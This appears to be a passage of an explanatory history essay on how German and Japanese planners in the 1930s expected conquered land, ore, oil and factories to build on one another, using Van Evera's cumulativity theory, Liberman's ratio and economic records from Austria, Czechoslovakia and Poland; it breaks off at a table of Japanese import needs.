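# German and Japanese expansion in the 1930s and the belief that conquest builds on itself

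## What does it mean for conquered resources to be cumulative?

Between 1931 and 1945 Germany and Japan each built an empire by force. Japan took Manchuria, then much of eastern China, then Southeast Asia. Germany took most of continental Europe. Their leaders had many motives, but the plans of both countries shared an expectation that captured farmland, ore, oil and factories would supply the means to take or defend more. Political scientists call resources of this kind cumulative. The expectation was partly correct. Industrial western Europe yielded a great deal to Germany, but much of the land that the two states took for food and raw materials yielded less than they had hoped.

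Planners in both countries started from the same piece of recent history, the Allied blockade of Germany during the First World War.

### The blockade of 1914–1918

Germany went hungry under blockade in World War I, while Britain fed its people adequately through four years of submarine attacks on its shipping, even though Germany had depended less on imported food. *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* (Broadberry and Vonyó, 2025) puts Germany's prewar production at about 80 percent of its own calories, compared with 35 percent for Britain, which had opened its market to foreign grain decades earlier.

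When the First World War began, the Allied navies closed the seas from the English Channel to Norway, and within a week German merchant shipping had vanished from the oceans. Kramer (2020), in *Naval Blockade (of Germany)*, counts some 1,500 ships: the Allies captured 245, another 1,059 were stuck in neutral ports, and 221 could sail only in the Baltic. Goods still reached Germany through the Netherlands and Scandinavia. The Allies tightened the blockade in March 1915, when they set out to stop all goods entering or leaving Germany, and again in 1917, when the United States entered the war and sharply cut its sales to Germany's neutral neighbors.

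German imports, at constant prices, fell from 10.8 billion marks in 1913 to 4.2 billion in 1917, a drop of 61 percent. Kramer gives a steeper fall, to one-fifth of the prewar volume by 1918. The daily ration per head fell to 1,344 calories in the autumn of 1916 and to 1,100 by the following summer, and people turned to the black market to survive. By late 1918 the meat ration was 12 percent of peacetime consumption. The death rate among women, which excludes soldiers, rose from 14.3 per thousand in 1913 to 21.6 in 1918. Estimates of German civilian deaths from hunger-related diseases range from 478,500 to 800,000.

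Industry and the army ran short too. Germany imported 90 percent of its oil, mostly from the United States, and 97 percent of its vegetable fats and oils. All its saltpetre, used in fertilizer and explosives, came from Chile. By the end of 1915 synthetic processes supplied 90 percent of the nitrogen for explosives and 70 percent of what farmers needed, but nobody found an equivalent for oil. In October 1918 one army group commander warned that without Romanian petrol the air force would be grounded within two months. Kramer judges that shortages of oil and industrial materials did more than hunger to shift the military balance.

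The blockade caused less of the hunger than most Germans of the time would have guessed. In Broadberry and Vonyó's calculation, imports had supplied 20 percent of food and fell by 61 percent, which removed 12.2 percent of prewar consumption. Home farms had supplied the other 80 percent, and their output fell by 40 percent, which removed another 32 percent. Lost imports therefore account for about 28 percent of the total decline, or 17.5 percent in another version of the calculation. The rest came from mobilization, which took men and horses from the farms for the army and nitrates for munitions.

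The calculation is rough because it uses the fall in all imports as a stand-in for the fall in food imports, though even if food imports had stopped, they would account for only 38 percent of the loss. It also counts the fertilizer shortage as a domestic failure, when farmers and munitions makers were competing for nitrates partly because the Chilean supply had gone. Neither problem is enough to support the popular story that the British navy starved Germany into defeat. Germany had gone to war with the countries that grew its wheat and fodder, and Kramer adds that much of what Germans called blockade was their enemies' refusal to sell.

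Few people made such calculations after 1918. A lost cargo was easier to picture than the link between conscription and an empty shop. The Allies also continued the blockade for eight months after the fighting stopped. The titles of a 1921 German film, preserved in German History in Documents and Images' *The Effects of the Starvation Blockade on Public Health* (1921), stated that a person needed 3,300 calories a day and that the government could allot only 1,344. The contrast was memorable but unfair, since the first figure is roughly what a working man needs and the second was an average ration per head. Broadberry and Vonyó, following the historian Nicholas Mulder, think that an exaggerated belief in the power of blockade shaped German strategy between the wars.

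The Nazi regime concluded that Germany needed autarky, or economic self-sufficiency, especially in the goods required to fight a long war. Germany could pursue this by making substitutes at home, such as synthetic rubber and fuel, or by gaining control of a larger area that already had the materials.

The First World War had tested the second way, with mixed results. Germany got iron ore from occupied France and coal from Belgium. Poland yielded few goods, though about 600,000 Poles went to work on German farms, some willingly and some by force. In Romania, British engineers sabotaged the oil wells before the Germans could use them. Broadberry and Vonyó conclude that this record offered little support for the large economic sphere in central and southeastern Europe that German planners became obsessed with in the 1930s.

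Japanese officers learned from Germany's troubles in the First World War. *The Rise of Autarky in Japanese Strategic Planning*, the opening chapter of Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War*, describes how Japanese staff officers in Europe began to report in the summer of 1915 that wars would now last for years, that no neutrals would remain to supply the combatants, and that a country without its own materials would lose. The Army Ministry assigned Colonel Koiso Kuniaki to study Japan's position. He translated a work on Germany's wartime attempts at autarky and concluded that Japan and its existing colonies could not sustain a modern war without control of richer territory such as China. Another officer, Ishiwara Kanji, spent 1923 and 1924 in Germany studying why it had lost. According to *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s* (Okazaki and Okubo 2024), he came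 to believe that Japan had to be able to outlast a blockade and that the resources of the Asian mainland would let it do so.

Okazaki and Okubo describe what followed for Japan as a self-reinforcing cycle, in which conquest in search of self-sufficiency brought sanctions and the sanctions prompted further conquest. The main dates for the two countries are these:

- September 1931: Japanese officers stage an explosion on a Japanese-run railway near Mukden, blame China and invade Manchuria.
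- March 1932: Japan sets up the state of Manchukuo in Manchuria. It leaves the League of Nations a year later, after the League denies the new state's legitimacy.
- 1936: Adolf Hitler, in a memorandum on a Four-Year Plan for the economy, demands that Germany free itself from imports.
- July 1937: A clash near Beijing grows into full-scale war between Japan and China.
- September 1939: Germany, which has already absorbed Austria and the Czech lands, invades Poland. Britain and France declare war.
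- April–June 1940: Germany overruns Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France.
- September 1940: Japan sends troops into northern French Indochina and signs the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy.
- June–August 1941: Germany attacks the Soviet Union. Japan occupies southern Indochina, and the United States freezes Japanese assets and cuts off oil.
- December 1941: Japan goes to war with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. Germany declares war on the United States.
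- May and August 1945: Germany surrenders, then Japan.

### Utility, extraction cost and the transfer discount

The planners held their belief loosely, as a matter of common sense. Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) stated it precisely enough to debate. He borrowed the idea from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who had applied it to domestic politics. Dahl asked whether inequalities in land, money, schooling and votes accumulate in the same hands or are spread among different people. If a landlord can evict his tenants and see how they vote, his land brings him votes, and the political power he gains protects his land. A secret ballot prevents this because he can no longer check how anyone voted. A literacy test for voters makes schooling a source of votes too. When inequalities accumulate, people fight harder over each one because the winner of one contest starts the next with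 an advantage.

Van Evera applied the idea to states rather than citizens, and to resources themselves rather than inequalities. A resource is cumulative to the degree that holding it helps a state keep or acquire others. This depends on the resource's utility, meaning how much it helps in taking or protecting other things, and its extraction cost, meaning what a conqueror must spend on policing, administration and transport to use it. If utility exceeds extraction cost, cumulativity is positive and the conquest makes the conqueror stronger. If the two are equal, cumulativity is zero and the conqueror's strength is unchanged. If extraction cost is larger, cumulativity is negative and the conquest makes the conqueror weaker.

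He illustrates utility by comparing Germany's arms industry with Cuba's tobacco surplus, which is less useful for winning other resources. For extraction cost, he compares Kuwaiti oil with Vietnam's farm surplus. The oil would cost a conqueror less to police because guarding a few oilfields takes fewer soldiers than collecting rice from thousands of hostile villages.

The value of a conquered resource and the cost of holding it both change over time. Naval powers needed timber for masts until steam replaced sail, and then they needed coal and coaling stations. Farmland lost value to conquerors as nationalism rose, because people who think of themselves as a nation are expensive to police. By the 1930s, when Germany wanted farmland in eastern Europe, nationalism had already made that land more expensive to hold.

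Industry tops Van Evera's list of cumulative resources in modern times because it produces modern weapons. Food and raw materials count if losing them would cut a state's output of arms. Bases, room to retreat, labor, and captured military equipment also count (three of the ten armored divisions that led the German attack on France in 1940 used Czech vehicles). But a territory that contains a cumulative resource, such as a mine, can still take more resources to hold than it provides, because the conqueror has to garrison the entire district to reach the mine.

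The power a resource provides also depends on who owns it. Van Evera uses the term "transfer discount" for the gap between the power a resource gave its old owner and the power it gives a conqueror. A steel mill, for example, usually adds less to an occupier's power than it did to that of the state that built it. The size of the discount depends on how much the conquered population wants to resist, how well it can resist, how effective the occupier's police are, and how much local cooperation the work requires. A machine-tool plant needs willing engineers, while a mine may need only guards and laborers. In rare cases, a resource gives a conqueror more power than it gave its old owner. Van Evera suggests that Pakistan, for example, might govern Muslim-majority Kashmir more easily than India does.

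Even at a total discount, when the conqueror gains nothing from the land, taking it from an enemy still serves a purpose because the enemy can no longer use it.

How much conquered resources help a state conquer more depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to take territory compared with holding it. If defenders nearly always win, a state with extra steel can equip more divisions but still conquer almost nothing, and a state that loses some steel is in little more danger. If attackers have the advantage, a small surplus of resources can be enough to take a province, whose resources then add to the surplus. The belief that conquest builds on itself therefore also assumes that conquest is easy, and a government can be right about one and wrong about the other.

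### Why the belief leads to conflict whether or not it is true

In the 2018 teaching notes *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera hypothesizes that war becomes more likely as it gets easier to use one captured or defended resource to gain the next.

A state that expects each conquest to make the next one easier has a reason to expand, even if it cares only about safety. If a hostile navy can cut off its grain, it wants land that grows grain. Then it wants oil to defend the land, and a buffer to protect the oil. The series has no natural end, because any resource can matter because it protects another. During the Cold War, American planners worried about Soviet bases in the Caribbean mainly because the bases might stop reinforcements from reaching Europe, and losing Europe would expose North America.

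Other states can make the same calculation about an expanding power. If small gains make later conquests easier, those states have reason to resist early, even over places that have little value in themselves. The United States opposed Germany and Japan partly because officials feared that a hostile bloc with the industry of western Europe and the resources of East Asia could threaten it. The same reasoning gives states a motive to destroy what they cannot keep, as retreating armies did when they burned crops and Allied bombers did when they attacked German and Japanese factories. When resources are not cumulative, losing one dispute does not weaken a state in later ones, so it can concede some of them.

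This argument holds even if the belief is wrong. A government decides on war using an estimate of what the conquered land will yield, and it learns the real figure only after occupying it. If it expects Ukraine to feed its cities, it will want Ukraine just as much whether or not the harvest eventually comes in. The states that resist also act on what they expect conquest to yield. Even if only they hold the belief, a gain that the expander regards as minor may lead to a major war.

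Van Evera argues more generally that most of the conditions that make war likely are rare today, but that governments often believe they exist, and that such mistakes lie behind many modern wars. He thinks states have more often than not exaggerated how cumulative conquered resources are. He makes an exception for mid-twentieth-century industry, which he judges to have been highly cumulative, citing what Germany took from its western conquests. Since states can misjudge cumulativity, their decision to attack does not show whether they were right about it. Checking that requires figures on what occupied countries actually produced for their occupiers.

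### A measure and an example

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, supplied a way to collect them. He studied the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr between the wars, the Japanese empire and the Soviet bloc, and he argued that a ruthless invader can profit from an industrial society. To compare such different cases he needed a common scale, and he used a ratio:

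cumulativity = share of the conquered economy's output that the conqueror extracts ÷ share of its own output that the conqueror mobilizes

At a value of 1, a factory in the occupied country is worth as much to the war effort as one of the same size at home. At 0.5, it is worth half as much. The share extracted should be calculated after subtracting the cost of occupation, because ignoring the cost of a garrison makes a conquest look more valuable than it is.

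The ratio falls when the conqueror extracts more from its own population, even if the occupied country delivers as much as before, so one should read it alongside the absolute amount. It also suits whole economies better than single materials, because an oilfield may be a tiny part of a country's output and still supply the fuel an air force needs to fly.

In a hypothetical example, a state with an economy of 100 mobilizes 50 for war. It then conquers a neutral country with an economy of 60 and extracts 25 percent of its output, or 15, after paying for the occupation. The state mobilizes half of its own output and extracts a quarter of the conquered country's, so cumulativity is 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 0.5. The neutral country could have mobilized 30 if it had gone to war itself at the same 50 percent rate, so 15 is lost to the transfer discount.

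| Situation (invented figures) | The state's forces | Forces against it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conquest | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| After it, if nobody reacts | 65 | 50 | 1.3 |
| After it, if a new enemy mobilizes 50 | 65 | 100 | 0.65 |

The second row shows the case for conquest as its advocates usually make it. The third adds balancing, the tendency of states to arm or ally against a growing or expanding power. The conquered country provides the same 15 in both rows, and cumulativity is still 0.5, but in the third row the conqueror ends up much weaker relative to its enemies than when it started.

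It takes little balancing to produce this result, since any new opposition greater than 15 leaves the state worse off than before. Even if the state had extracted half of the neutral country's output, for a cumulativity of 1, it would have had 80 against 100. To return to even terms against the new coalition, it would have had to extract 50 out of 60, or 83 percent, a far larger share than it raises at home.

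The gross gain from conquest is what a conquered economy adds to the conqueror's strength, after the cost of occupation but before anyone else responds. The gain after balancing also accounts for the new enemies the conquest made and the extra arms it led old enemies to acquire. Liberman's ratio measures the gross gain. *Vassals can be good for you*, a 1996 review of his book in Times Higher Education, gives two examples of balancing. Japan's move into Southeast Asia led to a clash with the United States, whose industrial strength far exceeded that of Japan and its empire combined, and Soviet control of eastern Europe led to the creation of NATO. The reviewer found the book clever but unconvincing. The objection doesn't invalidate the ratio, but it weakens any argument that concludes from a high ratio alone that conquest made the conqueror stronger.

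Much then depends on whether the new enemy would have joined the war anyway. If so, the state in the example would have faced the same 100 with only 50 of its own had it not made the conquest. The extra 15 was worth having because it raised the ratio from 0.5 to 0.65, rather than lowering it from 1.0. Leaders who think they are in a window, a period in which their relative strength is about to fall, tend to reason this way, and even a poor yield can seem to them worth a war.

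## How did the search for self-sufficiency lead Germany to conquest?

Hitler settled on conquest as the answer to Germany's supply problem years before he had an army. In *The Wages of Destruction*, an economic history of the Nazi regime, Adam Tooze argues that Hitler wanted a European empire strong enough to take on the United States. Gustav Stresemann, foreign minister from 1923 to 1929, had relied on trade and finance rather than force, according to Tooze's introduction. Stresemann sought financial ties with the United States and closer links between German and French industry, with the support of all the parties in the governing coalition.

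The Nazi party won less than 3 percent of the vote in the May 1928 election. That summer Hitler dictated a book on foreign policy that attacked Stresemann's approach, but he never published it. Historians call it the Second Book because it followed *Mein Kampf*. It was first published in 1961.

The book starts with the problem of feeding a growing population on a fixed amount of land. Hitler rejected the usual remedies. Better farming could raise yields only so far, and birth control would leave Germany with fewer and, he thought, worse people. He argued that emigration took the most energetic Germans, many of whom strengthened a rival by going to America. Exports could pay for imported food, but every industrial country wanted the same markets, and a country that lived by overseas trade would eventually have to face the British navy. He proposed instead to take land from Russia.

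Hitler attributed America's economic strength to its size. American firms sold to a huge home market, so they could make cars cheaply while paying high wages, and European exporters struggled to compete. He also thought that Germans would judge their own lives by American standards, so a government that merely kept them fed would not satisfy them for long. He reasoned that with enough land Germany could feed more people, who would supply more soldiers to hold the land or take more of it. This reasoning is close to a pure statement of cumulativity. Hitler gave little thought to what it would cost to govern a hostile population and extract resources from it, because he meant to clear the land of its inhabitants.

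### Rearmament and the shortage of foreign exchange

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Military spending rose from 1 percent of national output that year to 10 percent in 1935 and 20 percent in 1938, according to figures from Tooze's book cited in *Hitler's American dream* (Times Higher Education). Making the new weapons required imported iron ore, copper, rubber and oil. Foreign suppliers wanted gold or a currency they could spend elsewhere, and Germany could earn these only by exporting.

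Rearmament made exporting harder. Factories busy with government orders had little reason to look for foreign customers, and Germany kept the mark overvalued, which made its goods expensive abroad. Tomasz Blusiewicz, in *Flucht nach vorn*, puts German exports at 12 billion marks in 1930 and 5.7 billion in 1939. Before the war, German export prices fell by 9 percent while import prices rose by 9 percent, so the same quantity of exports bought about a sixth less. Demand for food also rose, because people who had found work were eating more.

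The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, reported 920 million marks in gold and foreign currency at the end of 1932 and only 84 million two years later, as Albrecht Ritschl (1991) shows in *Die deutsche Zahlungsbilanz 1936-1941 und das Problem des Devisenmangels vor Kriegsbeginn*. Hjalmar Schacht, the bank's president and head of the economics ministry, responded in September 1934 with the New Plan, which limited imports to what Germany's exports paid for and let officials decide which goods it needed most. Much of Germany's trade ran through clearing accounts, in which two countries set their sales to each other against their purchases and paid little or no cash. A country that sold Germany more than it bought was in effect lending Germany the difference.

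By 1936 Schacht and the agriculture minister, Walther Darré, were fighting over how much foreign exchange should go to food. Hitler gave control of foreign exchange to Hermann Göring, the head of the air force. Göring forced Germans to sell their foreign shares and other assets abroad and give the state the proceeds. Ralf Banken, in a chapter of Brechtken and Loose's *From the Reichsbank to the Bundesbank* (2024), estimates that this brought in at least 1.15 billion marks by the start of the war, but the assets could be sold only once.

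Banken doubts that Germany ever came close to running out of foreign exchange. The Reichsbank always met its foreign obligations, partly because it had cut what it paid to creditors and partly because the forced sales, and later the plunder of Austria and Czechoslovakia, brought in more. Foreign exchange was still short, however. Ritschl points out that earning more abroad would have required painful changes at home, including slower rearmament, and the regime refused to make them.

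### The memorandum of August 1936

Hitler gave his own answer in a secret memorandum in August 1936. In 1944 he gave a copy to Albert Speer, his armaments minister. In a note printed in the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Extracts from Hitler's Memorandum Concerning the Four Year Plan*, Speer recalled Hitler explaining that he wrote it because the economics ministry and German business were resisting his large projects.

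In the memorandum published in English as *Hitler's Confidential Memo on Autarky* (1936), Hitler began by arguing that the Soviet Union's military power was growing every year and that a confrontation was certain. He concluded that Germany had to build the best army in the world as quickly as possible and put this ahead of every other goal.

He then argued that Germany had too many people to feed from its own soil, and that the economic recovery had made this worse. The six or seven million unemployed had bought little. About 20 million people who had once lived on 50 marks a month at most now had 100 to 120, and they were spending more on food. Industry could make more household goods for them, but farmers could not raise their yields much further.

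Imports would have to fill the gap, and Germany had to find a way to pay for them. Hitler thought that Germany could export more in theory but probably not in practice, because competition for foreign markets was severe. It could buy food with the foreign exchange it was spending on raw materials, but this would damage industry, perhaps fatally. He refused to consider taking the money from rearmament.

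Some officials wanted to make fewer munitions and store the metal for wartime. Hitler replied that storing copper would leave the army short of shells in the first months of fighting. He also thought no state could store enough for a war longer than about a year. Saving foreign currency was no safer, since Germany had owned large assets abroad during the First World War and had failed to turn them into enough fuel, rubber, copper or tin.

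Hitler's "final solution" was to extend Germany's living space or the sources of its raw materials and food. Until that was possible, he proposed a "temporary easing" in which Germany would produce at home whatever its mines and chemical plants could, regardless of price, and save foreign exchange for everything else. "Final solution" referred here to supplies; the regime later used the phrase for the murder of Europe's Jews.

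Hitler did not expect Germany to become self-sufficient within its existing borders. He saw autarky at home as a step toward conquest, since synthetic fuel and rubber would let the army fight a war for more land. He demanded that the army be ready for action and the economy ready for war within four years.

The weak point in this reasoning is the premise that Germany could not cut arms spending. Hitler also assumed that exports could not grow, which left him little choice except to take land. Slower rearmament would have reduced the need for imported metal and freed factories to produce exports. He gave figures in tons for the fuel, rubber and ore that Germany should produce, but did not estimate what the new territory would yield or what holding it would require.

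### What the Four-Year Plan produced

Göring took charge of the resulting Four-Year Plan in October 1936. In December he told a meeting of industrialists that Germany was already at war, "only the guns are not yet being fired." The main products compare as follows:

| Product | Output in 1936, according to Hitler (tons) | Output he thought Germany could have reached (tons) | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
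| Petroleum | 700,000–800,000 | 3 million | 2.34 million tons in 1938, 6.26 million in 1942 |
| Synthetic rubber | A few thousand | 70,000–80,000 | About 5,000 tons in 1938, nearly 100,000 in 1942 |
| Iron ore | 7 million | 20–25 million, or even 30 million | About half as much again by 1938 |

The later oil figures come from History Learning Site's *Results of the Four Year Plan*. They include products that Hitler left out, since the series starts at 1.79 million tons in 1936. In this series, output rose by 31 percent in two years, although Hitler had told industry to finish the job in 18 months. Planners also raised the target to 13.83 million tons, so even the much higher output of 1942 was only 45 percent of it. Rubber did best in the end, but the big plants came too late for the campaigns of 1939 and 1940.

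Domestic production was expensive. Synthetic petrol and rubber cost several times as much as imports. According to Hitler's memorandum, German ore contained 26 percent iron and Swedish ore 45 percent. A blast furnace therefore needed about 3.8 tons of German ore for each ton of iron, compared with 2.2 tons of Swedish ore. Steelmakers objected that they would also have to convert their furnaces. When private firms held back, the state set up its own company, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring, to exploit the poor ore around Salzgitter.

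Hitler called these costs irrelevant. He argued that an expensive German tire was better than a cheap foreign one that Germany had no foreign currency to buy. This was reasonable as far as it went, but the new plants also used steel, coal and labor that Germany needed for weapons and exports. Blusiewicz adds that poor domestic materials lowered the quality of German goods and made them harder to sell abroad. The program was meant to relieve the shortage of foreign exchange, but it also reduced how much Germany could earn from exports.

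### The Hossbach meeting

By the autumn of 1937, a steel shortage was causing rearmament to fall behind its targets. According to Wright and Stafford in *A Blueprint for World War?*, the frustrated service chiefs pressed for a meeting with Hitler. They got one on November 5, and he used it to talk about war. Five days later his military adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, wrote up the discussion in a document now called the Hossbach memorandum, published in English as *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (1937).

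Hitler had become more definite about the limits of autarky. Germany could supply its own coal, iron and light metals, but not copper or tin, and he flatly denied that it could feed itself. Fertilizer had already begun to exhaust the soil. Births exceeded deaths by 560,000 a year, and a bad harvest could make the cost of imported food catastrophic.

Hitler did not think trade could solve the problem either, even if Germany found the money. Germany's imports crossed seas that Britain dominated, and the blockade of 1914–1918 had shown that they could be stopped. He argued that Germany needed farmland in Europe, where a navy could not cut it off. He expected the new land to be enough for one or two generations and left later needs to their successors. He said the question for Germany was where it could gain the most at the lowest cost.

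Hitler wanted to act by 1943–1945 at the latest, partly because of Germany's supply problem. He believed that by then other countries would be catching up in armaments, Germany's weapons would be aging, and any year could bring a food crisis that the country lacked the foreign exchange to meet.

Germany's first targets were Austria and Czechoslovakia, which Hitler valued mainly for their position. Taking them would remove a threat to Germany's flank in a war with France, shorten its borders and free troops for use elsewhere. He also expected their people to supply about 12 new divisions. The two countries would provide food for 5 to 6 million people, but only if Germany took it from the existing population by expelling 2 million people from Czechoslovakia and 1 million from Austria. The indictment read at Nuremberg on November 20, 1945 described these conquests as preparation for further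 aggression.

The war minister, Werner von Blomberg, and the army commander, Werner von Fritsch, repeatedly warned Hitler that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies. Hitler thought that Britain had almost certainly written off the Czechs already, and that France probably had too.

The record is a better guide to what Hitler wanted than to when he would act. He said he would move early if civil war paralyzed France or if France went to war with another country, most likely Italy. Neither happened, but Germany still took Austria four months later.

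### Austria and Czechoslovakia

German troops entered Austria in March 1938. Within days a German law put the Austrian central bank into liquidation, and the Reichsbank moved the Austrian bank's 78 tonnes of gold to Berlin, according to *The central bank during the Third Reich*, a history by the bank's successor, the OeNB. The gold was worth about 219 million marks at the official price, nearly three times the Reichsbank's own published reserves. Austrians also had to surrender their private gold and foreign currency. The authorities offered a good exchange rate to those who came forward early and threatened to compel the rest.

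Ritschl estimates the total in gold and cash at about 1 billion marks, and Banken gives 782 million for Austrian foreign exchange. Much of the difference arises because Ritschl used the favorable exchange rate offered to Austrians. His total would be about 700 million at the official gold value.

Germany spent the money almost at once. Ritschl worked from secret balance-of-payments records and found that the gold and cash from Austria covered the shortfall of 1938. His figures show how the regime paid its way from year to year:

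| Year | Net credit from clearing partners | Drawn from the Reichsbank's published reserve | Other foreign assets sold or seized | Main origin of those assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 322 | 312 | – | – |
| 1935 | 111 | −4 | – | – |
| 1936 | −84 | 16 | – | – |
| 1937 | −105 | −4 | 780 | Germans' own holdings abroad |
| 1938 | 102 | 0 | 1,000 | Austria |
| 1939 | 22 | −1 | 321 | Austria and Czechoslovakia |
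| 1940 | 618 | 0 | 1,505 | France |

(Millions of marks. A minus sign means that Germany repaid credit or added to its reserve.)

Germany was living on its own savings in 1937 and on other countries' savings from 1938. The money taken from Austria paid for raw materials that the arms industry needed, so this conquest helped prepare the next one. Austria also had several hundred thousand unemployed workers when German employers were running out of people to hire. It had a large iron mine in Styria, whose owner the Reichswerke later took over. Austria's location was probably more valuable than any of these, because German forces now stood on three sides of the Czech lands, including the southern border, where the Czech fortifications were weakest.

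At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Germany have the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. The Czechs lost most of their fortifications without a battle. Investors had feared war, and their relief allowed the German government to sell 1.85 billion marks of bonds. But when the Reichsbank offered another 1.5 billion marks of debt in late November, a third of it went unsold, according to Blusiewicz, citing Tooze.

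Notes on the Crises (2024) reports that Schacht and his fellow directors wrote to Hitler in January 1939 to warn that the Reichsbank's gold and foreign exchange were gone and that state finances were close to collapse. Hitler dismissed Schacht. Ritschl calculates that the bank still held foreign assets worth about 750 million marks, largely from Austria, so the warning about reserves was exaggerated. The directors had a motive to exaggerate because they wanted Hitler to cut arms spending.

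German troops occupied Prague on March 15, 1939, and a special Reichsbank unit went straight to the Czech national bank. A week after the invasion, the German military's economic staff expected 500 million marks in gold and foreign exchange, but Ritschl puts the actual figure at about 190 million and Banken at 179 million, with another 45 million from a levy in the Sudetenland. More than half of the Czech gold stayed out of German hands.

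The weapons were worth more to Germany than the gold. Hitler told the Reichstag in April that the army had taken 469 tanks, more than 2,000 artillery pieces and over a million rifles. Germany also gained the Škoda works and other modern arms factories, with their skilled workers, and kept them producing. It used Czech tanks in Poland in 1939 and many more of them in France in 1940. Of Germany's gains before the war, these weapons and factories came closest to what Van Evera means by a cumulative resource.

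Blomberg and Fritsch had been right to worry about how Britain and France would react, though the reaction came a year later than they feared. Britain had accepted the Munich agreement because it believed Hitler wanted only to bring Germans into Germany. The occupation of Prague, a mostly Czech city, showed that he wanted more, and on March 31, 1939, Britain promised to defend Poland's independence. Germany had gained the means to equip several divisions, but it had also made its next conquest much more likely to start a war with Britain and France.

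### Poland

Historians disagree about how far economic trouble pushed Germany into attacking Poland in September 1939. Blusiewicz, reviving an argument the historian Timothy Mason made in the 1970s, thinks it contributed a great deal. The labor ministry estimated a shortage of a million workers at the end of 1938, and by August 1939 only 34,000 people were unemployed in a country of 80 million. The government was borrowing short-term and printing money. Blusiewicz thinks Hitler could accept austerity, let the Four-Year Plan run on into a financial crisis, or plunder Poland and keep rearming. Hitler told his commanders on August 22 that the economy could hold out for only a few more years, though he was trying to persuade them to fight.

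The foreign-exchange figures fit this account less well. Ritschl finds that the shortage was worst around the turn of 1938, and that Austria's reserves then made it much less urgent. If Germany had gone to war mainly to seize foreign exchange, early 1938 would have been the likeliest time. In 1939 its exports again exceeded its imports, and Banken estimates that it had more than 800 million marks in gold and foreign exchange when it attacked Poland. Ritschl's evidence makes it hard to argue that a lack of foreign currency forced Hitler to attack when he did, but it does not settle the matter for labor or government borrowing, where the pressure was still growing.

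Hitler was also still worried about food. On August 11 he met Carl Burckhardt, the League of Nations commissioner in Danzig, and reportedly told him that he needed Ukraine so that nobody could starve Germany out again as in the last war. Burckhardt did not publish this remark until 1960, and some historians doubt it because he left it out of his reports at the time. But Hitler had been arguing for land in the east since the 1920s.

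Twelve days after that conversation, Germany signed a pact with the Soviet Union, which ruled Ukraine. Hitler told his commanders not to fear a blockade, because the east would supply grain, cattle, coal, lead and zinc. Like the synthetic fuel plants, Soviet deliveries of grain and oil under the trade agreements that followed supplied Germany while it fought in the west. Hitler could treat the arrangement as temporary, and he invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

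Poland gave Germany the coal and heavy industry of Upper Silesia and, above all, labor. Within months several hundred thousand Polish prisoners and civilians were working in Germany, most of them on farms that had lost workers to the factories and the army. But Poland did not ease Germany's shortage of foreign exchange. Ritschl finds that in 1940 more foreign exchange flowed from Germany to occupied central Poland than came back.

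In 1937 Hitler discussed France as an enemy to keep from interfering while Germany looked for farmland elsewhere. Germany defeated France in June 1940, and about 1.4 billion marks of the foreign exchange that Germany used that year came from France, more than it had taken from Austria and Czechoslovakia together.

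## How did the search for self-sufficiency lead Japan to conquest?

Japan fought on the Allied side in the First World War, but its army had modeled itself on Germany's and studied Germany's defeat closely. According to Michael Barnhart, interviewed for ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, the officers concluded that they had copied the right army, the best in the war man for man, and that Germany had lost because it depended on imports. Japan depended on imports even more than Germany had.

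Japan's total war officers believed that whole economies would decide future wars and that Japan had to control its own resources. They often disagreed about how to achieve this. Ishiwara Kanji, who helped plan the seizure of Manchuria in 1931, tried to keep the army out of a larger war with China in 1937.

### The total war officers

Koiso Kuniaki toured northern and central China for his wartime study of Japan's position. According to *The Rise of Autarky in Japanese Strategic Planning*, he recommended that Japan control richer territory. He also recommended planning how to convert the whole economy to war, because extra ore would be useless if Japan could not quickly turn it into weapons.

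The army began on the plan at once, but civilian politicians and ministries guarded their powers. In March 1918 parliament passed a law that let a central office direct war industries, but only during a full-scale war, not during an "incident," the word the government later used for its war in China. A stronger planning board, founded in 1920, lasted two years. Ugaki Kazunari, an associate of Koiso's, became army minister in 1924 and accepted the loss of four divisions in return for some mechanized units and a new mobilization agency, a trade that many officers held against him for years.

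Ugaki put Nagata Tetsuzan in charge of the Army Ministry's mobilization section. Nagata had spent seven years in Germany and Scandinavia. According to *Planning for War* (Smethurst, 2020), many people considered him the most brilliant staff officer in Japan. In 1921 he and two other majors had met in Baden-Baden and agreed to break the hold of the army's ruling clique and prepare the nation for total war. They founded study groups in Japan that led in 1929 to the Issekikai, a society of forty officers that included Ishiwara and Tojo Hideki, who was prime minister when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

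Ugaki's new agency, the Cabinet Resources Bureau, opened in 1927. Two years later the bureau told every ministry to work out the minimum it would need of each material for two years of total war. The bureau also held a ten-day mobilization exercise around Osaka and Kyoto, with imaginary gas attacks on northern Kyushu and military officers in control of real factories. Officials measured the output of goods ranging from aspirin to fuel oil. The bureau could now tell the army which materials Japan lacked, but it had no way to supply them.

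Ishiwara had a theory about the war he wanted Japan to prepare for. In Germany he had followed a debate between supporters of a strategy of annihilation, which seeks decisive battles, and supporters of a strategy of exhaustion, which wears the enemy down. According to Furse, he came to believe that history alternated between the two. Since the First World War had been a war of exhaustion, he expected the next to be one of annihilation. 500 Yojanas' *Gen. Ishiwara's Violent Millennialist Vision* says he combined this theory with Nichiren Buddhism, which taught that the world was in a late age of decline. In this account, he foresaw a final war between a West led by the United States and an Asia led by Japan, with the winner leading humanity from then on.

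Japan might have to hold out for years under blockade before the final war. Okazaki and Okubo report that in 1929 Ishiwara called for a single economic plan for Japan, Manchuria and northern China, on the assumption that an enemy would cut off all three. He saw the occupation of Manchuria as the first step.

Furse points out that Japan needed more resources before it could fight a long war, but any fighting would drain the resources it had and expose its shipping to attack. This program could work only if Japan took its base with little fighting and then had years of peace in which to develop it.

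### What Japan had to import

The materials that Japan most needed came largely from countries it might have to fight:

| Material | Dependence on imports | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
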